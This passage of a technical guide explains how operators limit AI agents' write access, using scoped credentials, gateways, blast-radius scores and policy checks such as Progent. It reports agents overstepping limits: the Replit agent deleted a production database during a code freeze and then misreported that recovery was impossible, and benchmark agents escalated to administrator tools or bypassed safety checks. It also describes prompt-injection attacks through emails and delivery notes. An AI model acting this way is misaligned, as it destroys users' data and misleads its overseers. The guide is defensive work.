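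Labels can also be wrong. Under MCP's specification, applications should trust labels only from servers they trust. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired destructive tools with the applications that might run them. If every application asked for approval unless a label marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive, they calculated, the destructive tool would still run without approval in 5.4 per cent of pairs. Including destructive tools that the researchers' detector had missed raised this to at least 10.6 per cent. Language models did most of the classification and counted some reversible actions as destructive, so some of the labels may have been right.

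A tool's written description can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions with the underlying code and found mismatches in 9.93 per cent. It illustrates the problem with a weather tool that also saves the city and updates the user's profile. In many of the mismatches, the tool did less than its description said, so the share with hidden writes must be smaller.

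*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes having a model draft the labels and ordinary software check them against the tool's declared scopes and, where possible, its code. When the code is unavailable, the operator can check the credential the tool uses. If that credential permits writes, the inventory should list them, even if the tool is described as read-only.

An accurate inventory also goes out of date. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that MCP has no built-in way to detect changes to a tool after its approval. The paper recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each approved definition. This would catch a changed description, but not new code behind an unchanged description. Operators' own decisions cause drift too. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that several reasonable additions can add up to far more access than the task needs.

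### GuardedAct's estimate of the blast radius

An operator can use the dependency graph to score a proposed action by the services it would disturb. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that uses this kind of score to check a language model's repairs before applying them to live services. The model may suggest only five kinds of repair: restarting a service, draining it of work, shifting traffic, limiting requests or rolling back a configuration.

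GuardedAct estimates the blast radius *B* of an action *a* as

*B*(*a*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s* | *a*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three hops of the target in the dependency graph. The traffic weight *w* is the service's request rate, scaled to between 0 and 1. The other factor, *p*, is nominally the probability that the action will degrade the service.

GuardedAct calculates *p* in a sandbox that contains a small stand-in for each service, connected like the real ones. It replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair to the target's stand-in and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its 99th-percentile response time is more than 50 per cent longer than before, or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. *p* is the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded.

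Suppose a repair affects four services with weights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sandbox gives values for *p* of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1:

*B* = (0.9 × 1.0) + (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 1.34

This is equivalent to 1.34 services at maximum traffic staying degraded for the full minute. The score has no fixed meaning, so GuardedAct compares it with scores from 50 past incidents and labels it low, medium or high depending on which third it falls in.

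Cai and colleagues stop at three hops because effects beyond that contributed less than 2 per cent of the degradation in a pilot study. The chain of failures at AWS was longer, so larger systems may need more hops.

A second score, called rollback confidence, determines whether the repair runs automatically:

*RC*(*a*) = 1 − (*B*(*a*) / *B*max) × (1 − *r*(*a*))

Here *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs suggested for the same incident, and *r* is a reversibility score. Cai and colleagues used 30 human-labeled recovery traces to set *r* at 0.90 for a configuration rollback, 0.45 for limiting requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for a restart. GuardedAct carries out a repair that scores 0.6 or more and sends the rest to a person.

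Because *B*max comes from the same incident, a repair's score depends on which other repairs the model suggests. If a restart with a blast radius of 1.34 is the worst candidate, it scores 0.10 and goes to a person. If the model also suggests a repair with a blast radius of 4.0, the same restart scores 0.70 and runs automatically. A configuration rollback always scores at least 0.90, so at the default threshold it runs however much damage the sandbox predicts. Replacing *B*max with a fixed limit would help with both problems.

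Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a benchmark social network with 30 pods, the units that run its services. They introduced five faults, including a memory leak and a bad rate limit, and repeated each 100 times.

| Method | Trials that recovered within five minutes | Previously unaffected services degraded | Successful rollbacks | Mean recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
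| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 55% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed rules written by hand | 66.0% | 19.8% | 62% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Model limited to five repairs | 78.0% | 14.2% | 70% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 61.4 s | 35% |

GuardedAct caused much less collateral damage than the unrestricted model, but over half of that improvement came from limiting the model to five repairs. The rest came with the sandbox, the gate and human review of 35 per cent of the actions. Cai and colleagues don't describe how the reviews worked or how long they took, so readers can't tell how much the simulation helped and how much human judgment did.

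Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12 per cent to below 2 per cent. It also cut recovery from 94 to 65 per cent and raised the share of actions sent to people from 5 to 80 per cent. Removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, even though loosening it had raised recovery. Both results could be right if the few repairs that the gate still stops at 0.3 cause most of the damage, but Cai and colleagues don't offer this explanation. They acknowledge that they used a single benchmark, that the estimate assumes a complete dependency graph, and that a repair can pass the sandbox and still target the wrong service.

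### What traffic weights miss

Suppose the shop also has a small service that pays suppliers a few times a day, with a traffic weight of 0.01. If the repair degrades it for the whole simulated minute, the blast radius rises only from 1.34 to 1.35. The least affected service in the earlier example added twice as much, 0.02, even though it might only display product reviews.

If the repair instead makes the service pay every supplier twice at normal speed, *p* is zero, because the sandbox checks only for slow responses and errors. It would also have missed the wrong price for the coffee machine, since every program handled €48 as promptly as €480. The reversibility score doesn't help either, because it depends on the kind of repair, so restarting the payment service gets the same 0.10 as restarting the review page.

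*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a different weight, which the organization sets between 0 and 1 for each resource from its own risk records. Supplier payments could then get 0.9 despite their low traffic. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) scores an action separately for confidentiality, irreversibility and the scope of a possible cascade, and takes the highest of the three. An irreversible payment to one supplier might score 1.0 for irreversibility and 0.1 for scope. Multiplying those two scores would give 0.1, while taking the highest gives 1.0. But a payment to every supplier also scores 1.0, so the highest score doesn't distinguish between the two. An operator could use it to pick out the actions that need the strictest limits, then rank those by the number of people or the amount of money affected.

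### Expected harm

These scores describe how bad an action could be, but not how often an agent is likely to take a harmful one. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, include both by adapting a formula that banks use for loan losses. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan it would lose and the amount outstanding. The version for agents is

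expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Nagaraj and Lee work for the Federal Reserve System but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. They describe it as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative.

Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the fraction left unrepaired. The repaired fraction is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. Suppose a wrong edit costs €20 per customer record, staff detect 80 per cent of such errors in time, and they can repair 75 per cent of those. They repair 60 per cent of the harm, which leaves €8 per record. If the agent can reach 5,000 records, one harmful action costs up to €40,000. The €20 has to be a cost per record, because multiplying a total cost by 5,000 would count the number of records twice.

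For the probability, Nagaraj and Lee start with *h*, the chance that any one step is harmful. Over *T* independent steps, the chance of at least one harmful action accumulates in the same way as it does over repeated tasks:

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

With *h* at 0.001, this gives 9.5 per cent for 100 steps and 18.1 per cent for 200. Expected harm for the 100-step task is about €3,800. This average doesn't describe any actual run, because under the formula most runs cost nothing and a bad one costs up to €40,000.

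Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling *T* raises the probability "super-linearly at small *h*", meaning that it more than doubles. Under their formula it slightly less than doubles, from 9.5 per cent for 100 steps to 18.1 per cent for 200. This is because some runs include a harmful action in both halves, and the formula counts each of those runs once. Growth is close to linear while the probability is small and then slows, since a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. Longer tasks are still riskier, but under these assumptions the risk never grows faster than the number of steps.

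The least reliable input is *h*. Harmful actions are rare, so there is little data on them, and attackers change their methods, which makes past rates a poor guide. Even if an agent completes 3,000 independent steps without harm, *h* could still be as high as about one in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To rule out anything above one in 100,000, the operator would need about 300,000 harmless steps under the same conditions.

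Steps aren't independent either. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes an agent that began enrolling a student with a standard tool, then switched after a temporary service failure to an administrative tool that bypassed all the normal constraints. The error on one step made a dangerous choice on the next more likely. If *h* rises like this as a task goes on, risk can grow faster than linearly, which a formula with a constant *h* can't represent.

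When harmful steps cluster in a few runs, the same average *h* also produces fewer but worse failures. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a planted instruction that makes all 100 of its steps harmful, while the other runs are harmless. The average *h* is still 0.001, but only 0.1 per cent of runs go wrong, compared with 9.5 per cent if harmful steps occurred independently. Each failed run contains 100 harmful actions.

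The three factors can also get worse together, because an attacker may make harmful actions more likely, hide them from the people who would repair them, and activate permissions the agent normally leaves unused. Multiplying the three averages then understates the harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Attacks occurred in 3 per cent of all runs but in 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of runs. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs themselves, so the size of the effect in a real company could be quite different.

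An operator who can't estimate *h* precisely can still use the formula to compare two designs. If a narrower credential cuts the records within reach from 5,000 to 500, expected harm falls by a factor of ten whatever *h* is, provided the agent doesn't find another credential when the narrower one is refused.

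## Granting write access: identities, scopes and separate environments

An inventory usually shows that an agent has access to far more than its task needs. Before reducing that access, the operator has to decide whose identity the agent uses, because every later limit applies to that identity.

### Whose rights the agent uses

An agent can have its own account or act through the account of the person who gave it the task. In its security guidance for agents, Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with a named human owner and a written purpose, and warns against giving several agents the same secret. If five agents share a secret, the target system's log won't show which one acted, and the owner can't cut off one without cutting off the other four.

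An agent that acts as the user has the advantage that it can't do anything the user couldn't. But people's accounts tend to permit much more than the agent's task requires. A support manager may be able to refund any order, export the customer list and change other employees' permissions, when the agent only needs to correct a phone number. The log also attributes the agent's actions to the manager.

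An agent with its own account can have much narrower access, and the log records its changes separately. But an agent that serves many people needs enough access for all of their requests, so someone with few rights may be able to use the agent's rights by asking it for something.

Microsoft writes that teams often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. They tend to discover this during an incident, when the logs show which tool ran but not who authorized it.

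### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program that misuses its own rights on someone else's behalf a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, let each user name a file to receive debugging output. UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the compiler kept a billing file that it could write to and ordinary users could not. A user who named the billing file as the destination for debugging output could make the compiler overwrite it. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which allowed the write.

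The compiler had some rights from the system and others from the user, and its requests didn't indicate which it was using. An agent has the same problem, and it also takes instructions as free text. If a customer asks a support agent to cancel someone else's order, and the agent's account can edit every order, the database will accept the change.

The usual remedy is to allow an action only if the agent and the user both have the right to take it:

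effective rights = agent's rights ∩ user's rights

For example, an agent may edit delivery details on any order but not close accounts. A customer may edit delivery details on their own orders and close their own account. When the agent works for that customer, it can edit delivery details on that customer's orders and do nothing else.

Software outside the model has to determine whose order the agent is looking at, using the user's identity from the login session. If the model decides this, a customer can get access to someone else's order by claiming to be that person.

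The rule doesn't prevent prompt injection. If an agent reads a planted instruction while working for a manager, it can still do anything that both it and the manager are allowed to do. An agent that runs overnight on a schedule has no user, so its own rights are the only limit. Both cases are reasons to keep the agent's own rights narrow too.

Hardy writes that the incident convinced him capabilities were necessary. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, a Tymshare user would have given the compiler the right to write to a particular file, rather than giving it the file's name. No user could have passed on a right to the billing file, because no user had one.

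### Narrowing the grant

Microsoft warns that a team may give an agent a broad read-only role, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and end up granting more access than intended. Separate tools and roles for reading and writing make this less likely, because the team can add one specific write tool without changing the agent's other access. The harness can also withhold the write tool until the task reaches a step that needs it.

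An operator can limit an agent's write access by resource, action, field and time. The agent that mispriced the coffee machine could have been limited to one supplier's products, to editing rather than deleting them, to the price field, and to the time when it was importing that supplier's file. It could still have written the wrong price of €48, but it couldn't have deleted the product or changed another supplier's products.

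Many systems don't support all four limits. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens, for instance, differ in where they apply but not in which operations they allow. The operator can put a small service in front of such a system. The service keeps the broad credential hidden from the agent and offers only the operations the agent needs, such as adding a domain.

Permissions that look harmless separately, such as reading confidential files and sending email, can be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* proposes keeping a list of forbidden combinations and checking each action against what the agent has already done in the session. In the paper's own test, all 544 simulated data thefts succeeded without the list. None succeeded with a complete list, but 39.9 per cent did when a single pair of actions was left out. Someone therefore has to think of every dangerous pair beforehand. The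 check also starts afresh in each session, so it would not stop an attacker who gets the agent to read a file in one session and email it in the next.

### Credentials that expire

A credential broker is a service that stores long-lived keys and gives out temporary access. When a task begins, the broker checks the identities of the user and the agent, works out which rights they share, and issues a token that covers those rights for a few minutes. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity permanent but making its additional rights temporary, so that the agent returns to a minimal role when the task ends. It also advises every system that receives a request to check the token again, because a system that relies on an earlier check is the weakest point.

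Some brokers give the credential to the agent, but it is safer for a gateway to add it after the request has left the agent's environment. The agent then sends only the name of an operation and its arguments. Because the agent never holds the credential, a planted instruction can't make the agent reveal it.

Expiry works well against forgotten and stolen credentials. If PocketOS's domain token had lasted an hour, the agent would probably have found an expired token in that file. Expiry does much less against mistakes made with a valid token. The deletion took nine seconds, so even a one-minute limit would have allowed it. The broker also becomes a valuable target because it holds everyone's keys, and it can itself be a confused deputy if it accepts the harness's claim about who the user is without verifying it.

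### A customer-support agent in full

Suppose the shop gives logged-in customers a support agent. It may read the customer's orders, edit the delivery note and delivery phone number, and propose refunds for an employee to approve. It has three tools, which all send their requests to a gateway. The gateway connects to the shop's PostgreSQL database through an account created for this purpose:

```sql
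CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO support_agent;

GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, status, total,
              delivery_note, delivery_phone)
  ON shop.orders TO support_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (delivery_note, delivery_phone)
  ON shop.orders TO support_agent;
GRANT INSERT (order_id, amount, reason)
  ON shop.refund_proposals TO support_agent;

ALTER TABLE shop.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
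ALTER TABLE shop.refund_proposals ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_own ON shop.orders
  FOR SELECT TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::bigint);

CREATE POLICY edit_before_dispatch ON shop.orders
  FOR UPDATE TO support_agent
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::bigint
         AND status = 'paid');

CREATE POLICY propose_own ON shop.refund_proposals
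  FOR INSERT TO support_agent
  WITH CHECK (EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM shop.orders o
    WHERE o.order_id = refund_proposals.order_id));
```

The `GRANT` lines limit the actions and fields. The account can't delete anything, and it can write to only two columns of an order. The policies limit the rows, so the account can read only one customer's orders and can edit them only between payment and dispatch. The last policy allows a refund proposal only for an order the account can read.

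When the customer logs in, the broker issues this token for the session:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-broker",
  "aud": "support-gateway",
  "sub": "customer:18204",
  "act": { "sub": "agent:support" },
  "scope": "orders:read orders:edit_delivery refunds:propose",
  "iat": 1791360000,
  "exp": 1791360600
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the customer and `act` identifies the agent acting for them, a format from the OAuth Token Exchange standard. The token expires after 600 seconds, and only the support gateway accepts it. For each call, the gateway checks the token's signature, expiry and scope, sets `app.customer_id` to 18204 for that one transaction, and runs a fixed query with the agent's arguments filled in.

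| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read another customer's order | The database returns no rows |
| Change the order total | The database rejects the update |
| Change the phone number after dispatch | The update matches no rows |
| Record a refund as already approved | The database rejects the entry, because the account can't fill in that column |
| Pay a refund | The gateway has no such tool, and the account can't reach the payment tables |
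| Propose a refund the customer doesn't deserve | The proposal goes through and waits for an employee |
| Write "leave it with the man outside" in the delivery note | The note goes through |

The shop didn't let the agent edit the address because a thief could use that access to redirect a parcel. But a thief could do the same with the delivery note, since a courier may follow instructions written there. Limiting which columns the agent can edit doesn't prevent this, because any free-text field it can edit can carry instructions to the next reader. The shop could close this gap by restricting the agent to a list of permitted notes, such as "ring the bell" or "leave at reception".

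Any database session can change `app.customer_id`, so the customer limit works only if the agent can't write its own SQL. PostgreSQL also lets every account run newly created functions by default, and some functions run with their owner's rights. A carelessly written one would be another confused deputy, so the shop has to withdraw that permission where it isn't needed. Turning on row-level security hides all rows from other ordinary accounts until they have policies of their own, so the shop should try these commands on a test copy before running them on the live database.

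### Which tools to offer

The support agent has no administrative tools to misuse. An operator might add some for emergencies and hope the model prefers narrower tools. The June 2026 paper *When Lower Privileges Suffice* uses a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test how well models do this.

Each of its 544 simulated scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, three low-privilege and three high-privilege. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone. The first call to each low-privilege tool returned a temporary fault, such as a connection error, but a second call would have worked. The high-privilege tools worked the first time. The researchers counted a case as excessive if, within five turns, the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege ones.

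Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 per cent of cases. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent, followed by LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Models took administrator rights or bypassed a safety check more often than they extended an action to additional users or systems.

Temporary failures made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in five cases, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. About 90% of its excessive choices therefore followed an error that it could have overcome by repeating the call.

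The researchers also added prompt instructions telling the agent to prefer the least privileged tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before going higher. The instructions lowered the rate, but their effect weakened as calls failed. General safety training was also unreliable. It made two small models far more likely to refuse harmful requests, but excessive tool use fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent in one and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent in the other.

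Training aimed at this behavior worked better. The researchers trained three small Qwen models on examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with low-privilege tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent. The other two ended at 39.7 and 18.9 per cent, and all three kept most of their general ability. The training scenarios were new but followed the same design as the test, including a first call that fails and a second that succeeds. Some of the improvement may come from learning that pattern, so it could be smaller with real tools.

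Models released since may do better, and the simulation is harsher than most real work because every low-privilege tool fails at first. But Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest rate, about 2.6 per cent by the paper's breakdown of risk types, and even that would mean about 260 excessive choices in 10,000 similar cases.

An agent should not have the broader tool when a narrower one can do the job. If the task occasionally needs the broader tool, the harness can add it for that step after a person agrees. The harness can also retry temporary failures itself if repeating the call is safe, so that most of the errors that lead the model to escalate don't reach it.

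### The Replit deletion

Removing a tool doesn't help if one of the remaining tools connects to the wrong database. Replit is a platform where people build and host apps by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app for the community's members. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a production database containing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* dates the incident to 18 July.

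Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and by SaaStr's count the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent was working on a development version of the app, which used the same database as the live version. SaaStr writes that it never expected the development and live databases to be "the same single database".

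The agent later said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it manually, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* questions how much of a production system this was, since Lemkin had built it quickly to try out Replit, and notes that he didn't publish the full sequence of prompts. In a post that California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* dates to 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and said this should never be possible. He also announced that Replit had started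 to separate development and production databases automatically. On 1 August, Replit (2025) introduced a redesigned database screen that made the two easier to tell apart.

Replit's *Development and production* explains how the separation works now. An app finds its database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which has one value in the workspace and another in the published app. The same code runs in both places, but the agent's sessions contain only the address of the development database. The agent reads live data through a read-only copy. An agent that ignores a freeze today could still wreck the development database, but it has no credential for changing the live one.

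SaaStr believes that this would have prevented the deletion. That seems right for a command like the one its agent ran, but an agent's changes can still reach the production database in other ways. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes in the development database to the live one. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the data in that column. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a temporary copy and waits for approval, so the protection depends partly on the user reading the warning.

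Users can also undo the separation by accident. Replit advises them to check whether they have saved another database connection in the app's secrets, where the agent can find it. Copying an app also used to copy its database address, so some copies shared a live database with the original until Replit shut these databases down on 8 June 2026.

A test environment is separate only if none of its credentials work in production. Northflank, which sells hosting, makes this point about API keys, and the PocketOS deletion illustrates it. The test environment also needs separate queues, file stores and email services. If a test copy of the shop sends its events to the live queue, a trial price change can trigger emails to 6,000 customers. An operator can check for shared access by running the credential search from inside the test environment and trying each result against production with a harmless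 read.

### Passing access to sub-agents

If an agent divides a task among sub-agents and passes on its own credential, every sub-agent can do whatever the original agent can, and an attacker needs to influence only one of them. Token Exchange can record who is acting for whom, but the August 2026 paper *Bounded Agents* points out that it doesn't reduce the access at each step, and proposes a gateway that does.

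The gateway gives each agent a scope of permitted resources, action types and kinds of data, along with a list of forbidden combinations. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway gives the sub-agent only the permissions in both the delegating agent's scope and the sub-agent's role. It also merges their lists of forbidden combinations, so the sub-agent can't drop a restriction.

The gateway also uses the weight that the organization has given each resource, which the paper calls its blast score. An agent has a ceiling on the total score it may use, and the gateway keeps count. *Bounded Agents* defines the maximal blast radius of an agent *p* as

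*BR*max(*p*) = *R*(*p*) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ *β*max(*p*) − *β*used(*p*)}

Here *R*(*p*) is the set of resources in the agent's scope, *β*max is the agent's budget limit and *β*used is the amount already used. The result is the set of resources in scope that the agent can still use without exceeding that limit.

The paper gives illustrative scores of 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer record, 0.78 for an external email and 0.88 for a production database. By default, each ceiling is 70 per cent of the one above it. Suppose all five resources are in every agent's scope, and an agent with a ceiling of 1.00 edits one calendar entry and then delegates.

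| Agent | Ceiling | Used | Left | What it can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Everything except the production database |
| Its sub-agent | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 | Calendar entry, shared document |
| The sub-agent's own sub-agent | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.35 | Calendar entry |

A sub-agent can't have more access than the agent that created it. *Bounded Agents* proves this by applying the same argument at each step in a chain of agents. Each sub-agent keeps only the permissions it shares with its creator, its ceiling is no higher, and it inherits the amount already used. If it didn't inherit that amount, an agent that had reached its ceiling could start again from zero by creating a sub-agent. Access can stay the same from one agent to the next, so whether it shrinks depends on the roles and ceilings the operator chooses.

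The proof covers only a single chain. If one agent starts ten sub-agents at once, the gateway has to count them all against a shared budget, or each could use the same remaining amount. The proof also covers only actions that pass through the gateway, which excludes those of a sub-agent that finds a password in a file and connects directly to the database.

The proof holds whatever scores people assign. By default, 40 per cent of a score depends on how many people or systems are affected, 40 per cent on how hard the damage is to reverse and 20 per cent on how sensitive the data is. If someone gives customer records 0.30 instead of 0.72, the last agent in the table can change them, and its blast radius is still no larger than that of the agent above it. The theorem guarantees that a sub-agent has no more reach than its parent, but not that either agent's reach is acceptable.

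The author ran 99 test chains of two to eight steps, and all behaved as expected. These tests show that the software follows the rules, but they are weak evidence of how it handles attacks the author didn't think of. On a public set of 510 simulated attacks that cause direct harm, 60.4 per cent still succeeded, because one permitted action was enough. Stopping those attacks requires checks on the arguments of each call.

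### What narrow access costs

An agent with narrow access may fail at legitimate tasks, and a team that often sees this happen will be tempted to give it an administrator account. *Bounded Agents* measures this effect across 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the gateway refused every action that needed approval, the agent's completion rate on users' tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points. When a simulated person could approve those actions, the drop was 8.6 points.

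The loss varied by type of work. With simulated approval, the success rate fell from 96.2 to 86.7 per cent on office tasks but stayed at about 60 per cent on travel booking. These figures reflect all the gateway's checks, including its forbidden combinations and its check that each action fits the stated task, so they don't show the effect of a narrower scope alone. They also come from tasks under attack, and real approvers take time and make mistakes.

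An operator can compare this loss with the harm that narrow access prevents. If each failed task costs €10 in staff time to finish by hand, 8.6 more failures per 100 tasks cost €86. Narrow access is worthwhile if it reduces expected harm by more than that. It probably would for an agent that can delete customer records, but might not for one that only edits draft documents.

An operator who starts with narrow permissions can reduce the loss by logging refused requests and adding a right when the log shows a real need for it. Excess permissions are harder to correct, because nobody notices when one goes unused.

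Refusing an agent's request carries a risk, because an agent that can't use one credential may look for another. ToolPrivBench doesn't measure this because it deliberately excludes errors such as "permission denied". An operator can test for it by placing a decoy credential in a test environment, refusing a legitimate request, and checking whether the agent tries to use the decoy.

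## Checking each write with rules and human approval

A credential that allows a €30 refund usually also allows a €3,000 one, because both are the same operation on the same system. To treat them differently, the operator needs a check on the arguments of each tool call.

The check runs in the harness or in a gateway in front of the tool, after the model proposes a call and before the tool executes it. If the check is ordinary code, planted text can't override it, and the same call gets the same result every time.

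### A small policy for refunds

Suppose the shop now lets its support agent pay small refunds itself. The refund tool takes an order number, an amount in euros and a destination. The shop writes this policy:

```
allow issue_refund
  when 0 < amount <= 50 and destination == "original_card"

ask issue_refund
  when 50 < amount <= 500 and destination == "original_card"

refuse everything else
```

For each call, the check finds the rules for that tool and compares their conditions with the arguments.

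| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `issue_refund(7731, 32, "original_card")` | The first rule matches, and the payment goes through |
| `issue_refund(7731, 432, "original_card")` | The second rule matches, and the harness asks an employee |
| `issue_refund(7731, 32, "card_4410")` | No rule matches, and the harness refuses |

A planted instruction in a complaint form might produce the third call. The policy blocks any call it doesn't list, so the shop didn't have to foresee that trick. The policy would also block calls to a new tool that someone forgot to write a rule for.

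The conditions have to be exact. Without the lower limit, the first rule would allow a refund of −€500, which a badly written payment system might treat as a charge. The check also has to use data from a source the agent doesn't control. To cap each refund at the price of the order, the check has to read that price from the order database, because the model could put any figure in the tool call's arguments.

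Such rules can catch an agent's own mistakes if someone has thought about which values are plausible. A rule that sent every price change above 30 per cent to an employee would have stopped the coffee machine's 90 per cent drop from €480 to €48, but it would have let through a wrong price of €400. The refund policy also can't determine whether a customer deserves the money, and it would pass ten wrongful refunds of €32 one by one.

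Many developers write their rules as instructions to the model instead, for example in CLAUDE.md, an instruction file for Claude Code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules in these files with the agent's built-in permission controls. Its automated classifier estimated that the controls could cover 16.6 per cent of the rules, but the paper's human labels suggest the true share is much lower. "Never commit secrets" is typical of the rules the controls can't cover, because permission patterns don't inspect what a file contains.

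### Progent

A fixed policy suits a refund agent because its job hardly changes. A general assistant may book a flight in one task and summarize email in the next, and a policy loose enough for both would permit too much in each. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has a language model write a policy for each task and uses ordinary software to enforce it.

Each Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum value, a list of permitted recipients or a text pattern. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. When Progent blocks a call, the agent receives an error message explaining the refusal, unless the rule is set to stop the agent or ask the user.

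In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". The policy changes as the agent learns more.

| What the agent has learned | Proposed change to the policy | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for that sender and subject | Uses this as the first policy |
| Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Also allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Asks for approval |
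| The user's Slack name is "alice" | Allow Slack messages only to alice | Applies the change automatically |
| A recent email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com | None, or allow sending email if the model is fooled | Asks for approval of any addition |

The last email causes the agent to try to send the inbox to Eve. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary to Slack and finishes the task.

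Progent limits the policy-writing model's exposure to planted text. The model first decides whether a tool call could justify a policy update, without seeing the call's result. It reads the result and drafts a new policy only if the call could justify one. Planted text in the result may still fool the model, so Progent compares the draft with the current policy.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

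*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A change narrows a policy if the old version already allowed every call the new one allows. The sets of allowed calls are too large to list, so Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver searches for arguments that the new policy would accept and the old one would refuse. If a rule changes from refunds of up to €50 to refunds of up to €40, no such arguments exist, so the change narrows the policy. If the new limit is €60, only the new policy would accept a refund of €55, so the change expands it.

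One update can remove a permission and add another. For example, the model might propose an update that limits Slack messages to alice and allows email to Eve. Progent's algorithm sends the whole update for approval, because the paper's formal definition counts an update as an expansion if it permits any call that the old policy refused. The paper's overview describes an expansion more narrowly, as a strictly larger set of calls, which doesn't fit this case.

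If the approver rejects the policy update, the old policy stays in force and the agent can still send Slack messages to anyone. Progent could keep the update's new restrictions by immediately applying a policy that allows only the calls both versions accept, and asking separately about the calls the update would newly allow.

Shi and colleagues guarantee that the set of permitted calls can shrink but never grow between approvals, a property they call monotonic confinement. This doesn't ensure that the first policy was sensible or that the approver was right. In the example, the useful addition and the harmful one both come from the text of an email, and the solver labels both as expansions, so the approver has to tell them apart.

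### Tests of Progent

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other agent scenarios, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. They report that task completion stayed close to the unprotected agent's level on both benchmarks. With other models as the agent, task completion without attacks held steady or fell slightly.

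In these tests, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore contributed nothing to the results, and the improvement came from the policies the model wrote.

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
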